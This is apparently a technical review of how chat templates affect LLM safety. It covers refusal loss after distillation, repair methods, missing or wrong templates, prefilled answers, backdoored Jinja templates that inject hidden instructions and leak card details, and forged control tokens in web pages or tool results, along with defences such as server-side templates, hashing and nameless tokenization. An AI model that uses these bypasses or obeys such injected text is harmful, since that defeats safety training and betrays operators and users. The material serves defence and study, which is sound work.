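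The study also gave the teacher and the student different templates. The Llama student's HarmBench rate was 39.8% when both used the chat template, 13.4% when only the student did, 11.4% when only the teacher did and 29.8% when neither did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but their figures don't clearly support this. Using the chat template for only the teacher or only the student left the Llama and Gemma rates within 2.5 points of the original students'. The largest increases came when both used it, but the Llama student also lost much of its safety on HarmBench when both used plain text. The comparison covers only safety, so the students with mismatched teachers may also have learned less.

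The loss also appeared when the students were tested on plain text. On SORRY-Bench, the Gemma student distilled with the chat template answered 71.5% of harmful requests in plain text, compared with 19.9% for the original. The Qwen student distilled with plain text looked slightly safer than the original under the native template, but in plain text it answered 57.7% of the requests, compared with 44.9% for the original. A developer who tested only the native template would have missed the loss.

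Budathoki and colleagues also removed parts of the chat template at test time to see whether one control token was responsible. Removing tokens also changes the original models' HarmBench rates, so the table gives each chat-template student's rate minus the original model's rate in the same format.

| Format at test time | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | +27.6 | +8.0 | +13.1 |
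| No sequence or turn boundaries | +9.4 | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| No role markers | +2.4 | +8.2 | −3.0 |
| Request alone | +4.1 | +2.5 | +0.6 |

The boundary tokens account for much of Llama's loss and almost none of Gemma's. No single component explains the damage in all three families, so a developer can't avoid the damage by leaving one token out of the training format.

These results all come from models trained on harmless instruction data with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and scored by automated judges. Distillation on code or long reasoning could give different results.

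### Repairing a damaged model

Training data sometimes contains harmful examples, perhaps because someone planted them in a dataset that otherwise teaches a useful skill. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. They mixed 1,500 harmful examples into training data for writing SQL database queries, summarising dialogues or writing shell commands. The attack success rate on 700 separate harmful requests rose to about 60%.

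A developer who discovers the damage often won't know which template the harmful examples used, and the damage spreads beyond that template anyway. When Guo and colleagues damaged Llama 2 under a minimal template, the attack success rate rose from 18.6% to 62.7% under that template and from 1.7% to 26.6% under the native one.

Guo and colleagues tested four existing repair methods and their own, which is the fifth in the table. Rollback moves some of the weights back towards the original model, and RESTA adds a precomputed "safety vector" to the weights. Soft-SFT fine-tunes again with a loss designed to extend refusals beyond their opening tokens, and SSRD corrects the model's internal activations. Each cell gives the percentage of SQL queries written correctly, then the attack success rate, for Llama 2 after damage under its native template.

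| Method | Native repair, native test | Native repair, minimal test | Minimal repair, minimal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model, for comparison | 0.0 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 18.6 | 0.0 / 18.6 |
| Rollback | 58.8 / 30.9 | 29.7 / 42.3 | 41.1 / 28.9 |
| RESTA | 60.0 / 6.3 | 35.1 / 24.1 | 3.6 / 53.1 |
| Soft-SFT | 35.8 / 6.3 | 0.1 / 36.4 | 0.0 / 49.9 |
| SSRD | 58.2 / 3.1 | 45.8 / 22.3 | 48.1 / 46.3 |
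| Two-teacher method | 62.6 / 2.4 | 59.8 / 19.7 | 56.6 / 28.3 |

Guo and colleagues mainly compare the outer columns, which differ in both the repair template and the test template. Some of that gap comes from the test template, because even the unmodified Llama 2 is less safe under the minimal template. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, since only the repair template differs. Repairing with the wrong template left RESTA 29 points worse, SSRD 24 and soft-SFT 13.5. Rollback did better with the wrong template, but was poor with either.

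Gemma's results support the same conclusion. The unmodified Gemma answered only 6.7% of harmful requests under the minimal template. After the model was damaged under the native template and repaired under the minimal one, the rate was 45.7% with RESTA and 64.6% with soft-SFT. SSRD reduced it to 6.1%, but SQL accuracy fell to 12.1%.

#### The two-teacher method

In Guo and colleagues' method, Routing-based On-Policy Distillation, the student starts as a copy of the damaged model. The two fixed teachers are the original model, which still refuses harmful requests, and the damaged model, which has the new skill. The training data mixes harmful requests with ordinary task examples, all in the template the developer has chosen for the repair.

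For every token position t, the source of the example determines which teacher supplies the target probabilities q:

q = the original model's probabilities, if the example is a harmful request

q = the damaged model's probabilities, if it is a task example

The student's own probabilities are p. Comparing p and q over the whole vocabulary would be slow, so the loss compares them on the teacher's K most likely tokens and lumps the rest together:

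loss(t) = Σ q(v) × log(q(v) ÷ p(v)) + q_rest × log(q_rest ÷ p_rest)

The sum runs over those K tokens v. The terms q_rest and p_rest are the probabilities the teacher and the student give to all other tokens combined. Training averages this loss over the tokens of each example, then over the examples, and adjusts the student to reduce it.

Suppose K is 1 and the original model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.9, while the damaged student gives it 0.2. The loss is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. When the student's probability reaches 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.04. On task examples the student starts out identical to its teacher, so the loss starts at zero and serves only to preserve the skill.

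In an ablation on Llama 2, with damage and repair both under the minimal template, removing the task teacher hardly changed attack success (23.0%, against 20.1% with the teacher) but lowered SQL accuracy from 60.7% to 56.3%. The method is also fairly fast, taking about 16 minutes to repair Gemma, compared with 118 for rollback, but it requires a copy of the original model.

How well the repair works still depends on the template. When the developer repaired Llama 2 under the minimal template after it had been damaged under the native one, attack success in the native template was 41.6% with 512 repair examples and still 26.0% with 6,500. Repairing under the native template brought it down to 2.4% with 1,500 examples. After a native repair, attack success under the minimal template was 19.7%, which Guo and colleagues count as a remaining weakness. The model is still weak there, but the untouched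 Llama 2 scored 18.6%, so the repair had undone nearly all the damage on this measure.

### What speaks for each choice

The evidence favours using the native template for repairs. The two-teacher method with this template reduced attack success on the SQL models to between 2% and 11%, regardless of which template was used when the model was damaged. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess which template an attacker used, but should still test the repaired model in other formats.

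For ordinary fine-tuning and distillation, the native template usually gives the best task performance but often causes the largest loss of refusals. A developer who chooses it should add refusals of harmful requests to the training data in the same template. Some of these requests should look like the task data, because added safety examples were least effective against such requests in Lyu and colleagues' tests.

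Training with several templates is a compromise with less evidence behind it. When half of the distillation examples used the chat template and half used plain text, the Llama and Gemma students kept about 90% of the quality gained with the chat template alone. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 38.9%, compared with 19.2% for plain text alone and 51.4% for the chat template alone. How the developer mixes the templates probably matters too. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn accidental links between formatting and behaviour when separate datasets each have their own style. If all the refusals used one template and all the task examples another, the model could learn to refuse only in the first, so both kinds of example should appear in every template.

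Adding a safety prompt only at deployment requires no extra training, and in Lyu and colleagues' tests the models kept most of the skill they gained from fine-tuning. This approach suits a hosted service whose operator writes the system message and can make sure every request includes it. It is a poor safeguard for a model with published weights, since anyone who runs the model can leave the prompt out. The developer of such a model needs to train it to refuse without the prompt and test it with no system message.

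## Serving a model with the template it was trained on

A developer can lose the benefit of a carefully chosen template when someone else serves the model. The operator's software may omit the template, apply another model's, or load an altered copy. The weights are the same in each case, so any change in refusals comes from the formatting alone.

An application can easily omit the template because serving programs often have two interfaces. A chat interface takes a list of messages and applies the template, while a text-completion interface takes a finished string and passes it to the model unchanged. vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, has both. If an application sends a bare question to the completion interface, the model still answers, but without the template.

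Some people leave the template out on purpose. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions, with and without their chat templates. All six were less accurate with the template, so the researchers dropped it. That was reasonable for a study of maths, but an operator who tuned a public service by the same score would mistakenly drop the layout used in safety training because the model scored higher without it.

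### What ChatBug measured

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues measured two faults. In the first, the template is altered or missing. In the second, the user's text runs past the end of the user's turn into the assistant's, and the model treats the overflow as the start of its own answer. They sent the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set, to eight models from 2023 and 2024.

Each cell below gives two attack success rates in percent. The first comes from a search for stock refusals, and the second from a guard model, which is a separate classifier that screens text for harm. ChatML is a chat format developed by OpenAI. In the last column, every answer began with the same few compliant words.

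| Model | Own template | No control tokens | Vicuna's template | ChatML | Answer begun by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | (its own) | 52.3 / 37.9 | 98.5 / 89.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.0 / 22.9 | 65.2 / 55.6 | 10.8 / 4.6 | 12.9 / 9.0 | 89.8 / 83.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 3.3 | 46.0 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 50.0 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 92.1 / 84.2 |
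| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 / 6.3 | 86.5 / 76.9 | 86.2 / 77.7 | not tested | 51.7 / 51.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 10.2 / 2.1 | not possible | not possible | not tested | 70.2 / 83.5 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.2 / 0.0 | not possible | not possible | not tested | 33.5 / 8.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.4 / 0.0 | not possible | not possible | not tested | 56.0 / 24.2 |

For most of the open models, a missing template did far more harm than a wrong one. Llama-3 answered half the requests harmfully without control tokens but almost none under either foreign template, and Mistral was safer under both foreign templates than under its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety learned with one template can transfer to another. Their test without a template partly fills a gap left by Leong and colleagues, who never removed it. Llama-3 apparently doesn't need its own markers to refuse if the text still looks like a conversation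 in which the assistant speaks next. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are exceptions, so a well-formed but wrong template isn't safe by default.

The two scores for Vicuna without control tokens are 50 points apart, so many of its answers probably neither refused nor helped. Guard models also have trouble with such text. *ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bypassed the template of Gemma 4 31B, which the serving software supplies, not the model file. Three quarters of the replies were degenerate, and the judges counted many of those as harmful. Any attack success rate measured without the template may therefore be too high, and someone should read a sample of the answers before relying on the rate.

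Jiang and colleagues also measured the effect without a judge. Over 50 instructions, removing the control tokens made a given harmful answer of up to ten tokens about ten billion times more likely on average. This factor is less extreme than it sounds, because making each of ten tokens ten times more likely is enough to produce it, and an answer that was almost impossible may still be rare.

An operator who tests a faulty server with direct requests alone could conclude that little has changed, even when the model has lost much of its protection against jailbreaks. Llama-2 looks fairly robust to direct requests in the table, with 12.7% harmful answers when the control tokens are missing. But three existing jailbreaks succeeded 7.3%, 32.9% and 5.8% of the time under its own template, and 83.3%, 51.2% and 94.0% of the time without the control tokens.

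### Training a model to withstand bad layouts

Jiang and colleagues tried three remedies on Vicuna, the most vulnerable model on average. The first was a system prompt that reminds the model to be responsible. The second, SafeDecoding, changes how the server picks tokens to make harmful answers less likely. The third, adversarial training, fine-tunes the model on harmful requests in faulty layouts. They used 60% of the examples for this training and kept the other 40% for testing. The attack success rates below come from the guard model, and MT-Bench scores helpfulness in conversations on a ten-point scale.

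| Vicuna with | Own template | No control tokens | ChatML | Answer begun by the user | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% | 6.28 |
| Reminder | 5.8% | 16.3% | 2.7% | 63.3% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.0% | 55.0% | 3.3% | 90.0% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 0.0% | 2.6% | 33.3% | 23.1% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 6.02 |

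Only adversarial training dealt with all the faults, and it took 20 passes over the data. It lowered Vicuna's helpfulness score by 0.26 points, or 4%, which Jiang and colleagues call significant. By their comparison, Vicuna fell from about the level of Llama-2-70B-Chat to below that of the much smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat. The reminder lowered the score by 0.21 points and SafeDecoding by 0.35, but both left most of the harm from answers begun by the user in place, so adversarial training offered the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness of the three.

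The near-perfect results probably overstate how well the training works, because the test used the same kinds of fault as the training. After five passes, the model refused almost all requests sent without control tokens but still answered a third of those sent under ChatML. Learning to refuse in one faulty layout had done little to make the model refuse in another, and operators can produce many more layouts than the handful in this experiment.

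### Later measurements on unmodified models

Guo and colleagues tested three original models as a baseline for their repair method. They used 700 harmful requests and three layouts: the native template, a minimal one, and a custom one of the kind an attacker might invent. The figures in brackets give each rate as harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests.

| Model | Native template | Minimal template | Bespoke template |
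|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.7% (170) | 18.6% (1,860) | 0.9% (90) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.3% (930) | 29.6% (2,960) | 11.6% (1,160) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% (240) | 6.7% (670) | 49.9% (4,990) |

With the minimal template, Llama-2 gives 1,690 more harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests, and Qwen2.5 gives 2,030 more. The relative increase is larger for Llama-2, at elevenfold compared with threefold for Qwen2.5, because Llama-2 started with far fewer harmful answers. The absolute increase is more useful to an operator estimating how much harm a fault would do.

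These counts are rough. With 700 test requests, sampling error alone gives Llama-2's count of 1,860 a range of about 1,570 to 2,150. The counts also cover only harmful requests. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a server would handle ten million requests before it received 10,000 harmful ones.

Gemma-2 held up best under the minimal template and by far the worst under the bespoke one, but Llama-2 handled the bespoke template without trouble. An operator therefore can't test a model with one wrong template and assume it will behave the same way with others.

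Budathoki and colleagues tested the original Llama-3.2-3B, before any distillation, with parts of its chat template removed or replaced. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 12.2% with the full template, 16.4% without the sequence and turn boundaries, and 22.3% without the role markers. It rose to 35.4% when plain headings for an instruction and a response replaced the control tokens, and was 35.7% for the request alone. The headings therefore gave no protection here, although Vicuna's simple template had protected Llama-3 in the 2024 tests. The reason may be that Vicuna's template names a user and an assistant, while the headings name a task. Zhang and colleagues found that the word "assistant" alone brought out a clear sign of harmfulness in a Llama model. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies used different models and requests.

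At least some newer models show the same weakness. DeepSeek V3.2 has a hosted fill-in interface, meant for text with a gap, and a chat interface that lets the client begin the answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested both with harmful requests, without any attack. On AdvBench, the model gave harmful answers to 40.6% of the requests through the fill-in interface and 1.7% through the chat interface. On XSTest, the rates were 53.5% and 0%. Anyone with an account could use the fill-in interface, so exploiting the gap didn't require the model's weights.

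In an informal test of small models in January 2026, a blogger called teendifferent found that refusals fell without a template, from 100% to 60% on Gemma-3-1B and from 80% to 40% on Qwen3-1.7B. The summary gives no sample size, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the exact figures. The direction can also differ between models. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that applying the chat template lowered harmful answers on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but raised them on Qwen3-4B.

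### Prefilled answers

A prefilled answer is an opening that the client supplies and the model continues. It has ordinary uses, such as making a reply start in a required data format or resuming one that was cut off. Even when the template is correct, a prefill puts outside text where safety training only ever put the model's own words. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, so a client who writes those tokens can bypass it.

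The position of the text matters much more than its wording. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested 32 open models by placing the same guiding sentences either at the end of the user's message or just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The sentences raised attack success rates by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points at the end of the message and 35 to 41 points after the marker. Models that reasoned before answering resisted somewhat better. With prefilled text, gpt-oss-120b gave no harmful answers on AdvBench when it reasoned at length, but its rate of harmful answers reached 35.2% when it skipped reasoning.

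In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and found that all of them were vulnerable to these attacks.

Hosted models differ far more. The table gives AdvBench results from *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* for services that were current in January 2026.

| Hosted model | Plain request | With a supplied opening |
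|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat interface | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The low rates have different causes. Grok's service returned an error for many requests, which suggests a separate safety filter, while the GPT and Claude models mostly refused outright. The test also imitated Claude's prefill format on services that may not support it. GPT-5.2 may therefore have processed the supplied text as an earlier message rather than as the start of its own answer, in which case its score would reflect the interface more than the model. Claude's result covers only short openings, and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse with Zhang and colleagues' long ones.

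### Whether any of this matters for open weights

A common objection is that none of this protects a model whose weights are public. One commenter on teendifferent's *Bypassing Gemma and Qwen safety with raw strings* called such safety work "completely pointless for open-weight models". The commenter argued that anyone with the weights can remove the guardrails, and that further training against bad layouts would only make the model worse.

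The first half of the argument is right, and someone willing to remove a model's safeguards doesn't need a faulty template. Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals from 13 models by erasing one direction in their activations. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, published by the research institute FAR.AI in June 2025, reports that Llama-3 models, especially the larger ones, complied with dangerous chemistry requests at high rates after researchers removed their safeguards.

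But the objection applies only if the person who gets the harmful answer has the weights and wants to misuse them. An operator who forgets the template doesn't intend misuse, and the service's users may not either. A teenager who asks a homework assistant about self-harm should get the response the developer trained, even if a stranger could misuse a private copy of the model. Hosted raw-text interfaces also let people exploit the gap who could never run or retrain the model. Running a large open model requires expensive hardware, but using DeepSeek V3.2's fill-in interface required only an account.

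The objection has some merit against adversarial training, which reduces helpfulness and which a determined owner of the weights can undo. It is much weaker against applying the right template on the server, which requires no retraining. The template can still reduce accuracy, and the loss was typically substantial in the maths tests above. An operator who wants that accuracy back should test refusals in the bare layout before adopting it.

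### What the operator can restrict

The most direct measure is to refuse raw prompts and offer only a chat interface. Jiang and colleagues couldn't test missing or wrong templates on Gemini and Claude because neither service accepted prompts formatted by the client. This restriction is a problem for clients that need raw text, such as code editors that fill in the middle of a file. An operator can serve them through a separate interface, limited to those clients, with a guard model checking the output. Such checks add delay and sometimes block harmless text, which is why, according to Jiang and colleagues, operators use them less often than other defences.

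A chat interface also moves the template to the server. Clients send messages with roles, and the server formats them all the same way. Otherwise each application needs its own copy of the template, and any copy can go out of date. But a mistake on the server affects every client at once. The operator should make sure that requests can't supply their own template or change template settings, because either would give the client control of the formatting again. Rendering on the server doesn't remove marker text that a user types inside a message, so that text needs a separate safeguard.

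Neither measure stops prefilled answers. Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 did not accept raw prompts in 2024, but when prefilled with a longer opening tailored to each request, they gave answers that the guard model classified as harmful 83.1% of the time. The simplest rule is to reject any request whose last message has the assistant role. If clients need a fixed data format, the operator can offer a short list of approved openings or a setting that restricts the output to that format. For a reasoning model, the server should write the markers around the reasoning stage itself so that clients cannot close that stage before it begins.

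For most public services, it's best to offer only a chat interface, apply templates on the server, and disallow arbitrary prefills. This requires no training and closes the routes with the highest measured failure rates. Adversarial training makes more sense for developers who publish weights and can't control how others serve them, provided they measure the loss of helpfulness on their own model.

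### A downloaded template is a program

Applying the template on the server helps only if the server has the right one. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions, loops and functions for handling text. The server runs the template on every request before passing the result to the model. A template that comes with downloaded weights is therefore untrusted code, although it looks like a formatting setting.

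Code in a template can attack the server itself. In 2024, a security researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a library for running models locally, rendered templates without isolating them, so a malicious template could run any command on the machine. The maintainers fixed the flaw. The general remedy is to render templates in a sandbox, which prevents them from reaching files or the network.

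Sandboxing a template doesn't prevent it from producing the wrong prompt. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, Fogel and colleagues altered templates to check each conversation for a chosen phrase and, when it appeared, add a hidden instruction with the authority of a system message. Without the phrase, the altered template produced the same prompt as the original. The February 2026 version covered 18 models from seven families and four serving programs. When the phrase appeared, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, and the models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Performance on ordinary inputs did not measurably decline.

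The choice of serving program made little difference because all four ran the template first. On three models, the attack's success rate deviated by less than 5% on average across the programs.

A later version added tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser. In one demonstration, a shopping agent completed a purchase normally while sending the buyer's card details to the attacker. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for hijacked agents, the hidden instruction succeeded 61% and 69% of the time on two models and 19% on a third. Defences that mark or filter untrusted text didn't help, because the instruction never passed through the user's message or a web page. On another benchmark, one defence cut the success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

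These tests measured false answers and misused tools, not refusals. The same mechanism could also weaken a safety instruction, though how often it would do so is unknown.

Downloaded models are exposed to tampering because the original developers usually publish only full-size weights, and volunteers make most of the compressed copies that people run. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for such copies, in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face. They uploaded several tampered models there, and the platform's scans raised no warning because they check for malware and unsafe file contents, and a template is plain text. Hugging Face and LM Studio, another distributor, had not committed to fixing this when the study appeared.

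Templates can also be used to make a model safer. Fogel and colleagues wrote safety instructions into templates, where users of a hosted service can't remove them. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, this raised refusals of malicious prompts by 12.5% on average, and the models refused no harmless ones. But the harmless prompts were factual questions that a model would be unlikely to refuse anyway, so the result is little evidence of how the models would handle sensitive but legitimate requests. The test also covered only one model per family. An operator who adds such instructions creates a new layout and should test it like any other change.

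### Checking the template before loading a model

Running a few sample conversations won't reveal a tampered template, because its output is normal until the trigger phrase appears. The operator has to inspect the template itself. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting it from the downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository. Their hidden block took up fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds, so a reader could easily miss it without a list of differences.

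The main weakness of this check is that it also flags changes that aren't malicious, such as instructions added by an organisation or bug fixes by volunteers. *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, for example, starts from the official template of a Qwen model and adds corrections from two other projects. An automatic comparison would flag it, and somebody would have to decide whether each change was acceptable. Scanners could look for suspicious patterns, such as code that adds a system instruction when the user's message contains certain words, but an attacker who expects the scan can disguise them.

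It is more practical to review the template once and then make sure it doesn't change. The operator compares the template with the one in a pinned (exact) version of the developer's repository, explains or removes every difference, and computes a hash of the approved template, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. The server can recompute the hash at each start and stop if it differs. This also catches accidents such as a lost line break, which would alter the tokens without looking like an attack. The hash shows only that the template hasn't changed since the review, so any fault the review missed would remain.

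The hash must cover the template that the server uses. llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models, can load a replacement template from a separate file at startup, and in tests by Gu, Dong and colleagues, the template for Gemma 4 31B came from the serving software. In both cases, an operator who checked only the model file would have approved a template that the server didn't use. The check therefore has to run inside the server after it loads its settings, and again after each update to the model or the serving software.

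## Keeping user text from being read as control tokens

A server can apply the right template and still produce the wrong layout, because the text inside a message can add control tokens. Every control token has a name, which is the string the template prints to produce it. Developers of open models publish these names with the template. When a user types one, or a retrieved web page contains one, the tokenizer normally turns it into the same control token that the template would have produced.

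Suppose the invented model reads a web page for a user, and someone has written the names of the turn end, the turn start and the system role into the page, followed by an instruction. The server meant to send a single user turn made up of 2 5, the page, and 3. The model instead receives 2 5, the first part of the page, 3 2 4, the instruction, and 3. The first 3 closes the user's turn early and 2 4 opens a system turn, which gives the page author's instruction the operator's authority. The forged 4 is indistinguishable from the template's own because they are the same number.

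Control-token forgery is a kind of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model should treat only as data. Users can also insert control tokens by accident, for instance when a programmer pastes a prompt log into a chat and asks what went wrong.

### How common the fault is

Most serving software renders the whole conversation as one string and then tokenizes it. The tokenizer should convert the control-token names that the template inserts, but not the same names in message content. It processes both with one function, and nothing in the string shows which characters came from the template. Before splitting the remaining text, it searches the string for names listed in a table of added tokens and converts every one it finds. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that vLLM does this with six chat and tool markers, in both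 user messages and tool results.

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues audited the tokenizers of widely used open models. They started from the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public hub and kept the 256 that had a chat template, had control tokens, and loaded without custom code. All 256 tokenizers produced control tokens from text in a user message.

The usual advice is to turn on split_special_tokens, an option in Hugging Face's tokenizers that encodes the names of special tokens as ordinary text. With the option on, users could still forge control tokens in 56.6% of the tokenizers. The share was 84.7% for Qwen models and 72.2% for DeepSeek models, but zero for models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

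The option fails because it covers only tokens that the model's developer has labelled "special", and 56.2% of the models have at least one control token without that label. The tokens it misses most often mark the start and end of tool calls, tool results and stretches of reasoning. The gap therefore affects tool results, where agents read text from strangers. Developers probably leave the label off because many programs delete special tokens from a model's output, and the software that runs the tools has to find the tool-call markers in that output.

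A second census had similar results. Zhan and colleagues grouped the 400 most downloaded chat models into 67 tokenizer configurations and found that 33 of them, covering 255 models, have tool or reasoning markers that the option doesn't affect. An operator who tests the option only on a turn marker would see it work and could wrongly conclude that the tool markers are safe too.

### Nameless tokenization

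Yang and colleagues propose a four-step method that gives the server separate ways of producing tokens for message text and for the template. They call it nameless tokenization because the control tokens keep their ID numbers and learned vectors but lose the names that text could match.

1. Copy the tokenizer, empty the copy's table of added tokens, and remove the step that adds sequence markers automatically. This copy is the content encoder. It splits ordinary text exactly as before, but no string leads it to a control token.
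2. Render the template with a placeholder where each message belongs.
3. Cut the rendered string at every control-token name. No message text is in the string yet, so the template must have written all of these names, and the server can replace each one with its number.
4. Put the messages in place of the placeholders and run everything between two control tokens through the content encoder in one piece. Encoding it in one piece keeps the token boundaries where message and template text meet the same as in normal use.

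If E is the content encoder and C is the set of control tokens that the template uses, the guarantee is

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

In words, no text can produce a control token. The web page in the example would still contain the control tokens' names, but the model would receive each name as several ordinary tokens.

The guarantee follows from the construction and doesn't depend on a list of forbidden strings. To test this, Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variations on control-token names, with changed capitals, added spaces and alternative Unicode forms. Of these, 27.3% became control tokens under standard tokenization, 5.1% with the option, and none under nameless tokenization. The new method requires no retraining, and on prompts without an attack it produced exactly the same tokens as the old one for all five models they tried.

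Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and describe a flawed shortcut, which is to call the tokenizer's splitting algorithm directly and so avoid the control-token table. This also skips the steps that prepare the text, so the encoder drops leading spaces, discards some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A developer who tests it only with control-token names would not notice these errors. In Kimi-K2, five tool markers are in the basic vocabulary and not in the table, so emptying the table doesn't remove them, and the encoder has to exclude their token numbers explicitly. Operators should therefore test the encoder with tool and reasoning markers and with ordinary text in several scripts. They should compare the token numbers, because a marker decodes to the same text whether it was encoded as a control token or as ordinary text.

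### Nameless tokenization or cleaning the text

The older approach is to alter the message before tokenizing it. Stripping deletes control-token names, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping swaps their characters for look-alikes. Yang and colleagues compared all three with nameless tokenization on five models, using harmless tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence. An injected instruction told the model to output a set phrase, and the attack counted as a success if the model did so, whether or not the answer was harmful.

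They also measured damage to content by asking 200 questions about blocks of text that contained the names. The model had to copy the block, give the first marker, count the markers or redact them.

| Treatment of message text | Forged user turn | Forged system turn | Forged tool result | Marker questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Stripping | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% | 2.2% |
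| Masking | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% | 59.9% |

Nameless tokenization preserves content far better. Even the untreated models scored only 8.5%, because a model that tries to copy the name of the end-of-turn token produces the real token and stops. This matters for services that handle documentation, source code or logs, though the test doesn't measure how often they encounter text containing token names.

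Stripping and masking stopped more of the forged user turns than nameless tokenization did, because they also remove the text that looks like a boundary. Nameless tokenization leaves that text in place, and most of the models still followed it. Its clear advantage is against forged tool results. An operator whose users never need to discuss chat markers could reasonably strip the names and also use nameless tokenization, so that a name missing from the filter's list still can't become a control token.

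### What the token adds to the text

Because nameless tokenization changes the tokens and keeps the text, it allows a simple decomposition. Yang and colleagues gave the models the same injected instruction in three forms. With no markers in front of it, it succeeded 62.4% of the time. With a forged turn boundary encoded as ordinary text, it succeeded 92.8% of the time, and with real control tokens 99.9%. So

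contribution of appearance = 92.8 − 62.4 = 30.4 points

contribution of the control tokens = 99.9 − 92.8 = 7.1 points

A deliberately misspelled boundary reached 93.0%, so the models evidently respond to anything shaped like a boundary.

Four of the five models already followed the instruction at least 98% of the time when the boundary was ordinary text, which left almost no room for an increase. On Ministral-3-8B, the one model with room, the control tokens added 32.8 points. The 7.1 points therefore don't show that control tokens hardly matter. With a second injected instruction, phrased as a verification request, appearance added 7.0 points and the control tokens subtracted 1.2, again from a high starting point.

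The system message in these tests stated only the task. When Yang and colleagues added a warning that the user message was data and that the model should ignore instructions in it, the results changed considerably.

| Model, with the warning | No markers | Forged turn, control tokens | Forged turn, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
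| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning blocked nearly all plain injections, but a forged turn got past it. The warning covers the user's message, and the control tokens in a forged turn mark the end of that message. Without those tokens, the attack's success rate fell by 48 points on Llama and 76 on Ministral. It did not change on GPT-OSS, because the warning had no effect on that model.

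Forged tool results also depend on the control tokens. Nameless tokenization cut their success rate on Qwen-3.8-27B from 66.2% to 14.5% without the warning and from 53.4% to 0.7% with it. Ministral, the only other model in the study whose template has a tool role, almost never followed forged tool results even without nameless tokenization, so the drop in the average comes from Qwen alone.

Zhan and colleagues provide broader evidence for agents. They hid a forged system turn inside a tool result and encoded the same marker characters either as control tokens or as ordinary text. Encoding the markers as ordinary text takes more tokens, so they padded the control-token version elsewhere to match its length. The table gives the share of 400 cases in which the agent called the attacker's harmful tool. In the last column, plain words such as "System:" replaced the markers.

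| Model | Control tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | Plain role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

The control tokens account for about 60 points on three of the four models. On Qwen3-8B they account for only 8, because the model can infer from the text that a new turn seems to have begun. With its reasoning switched off, they account for 50.

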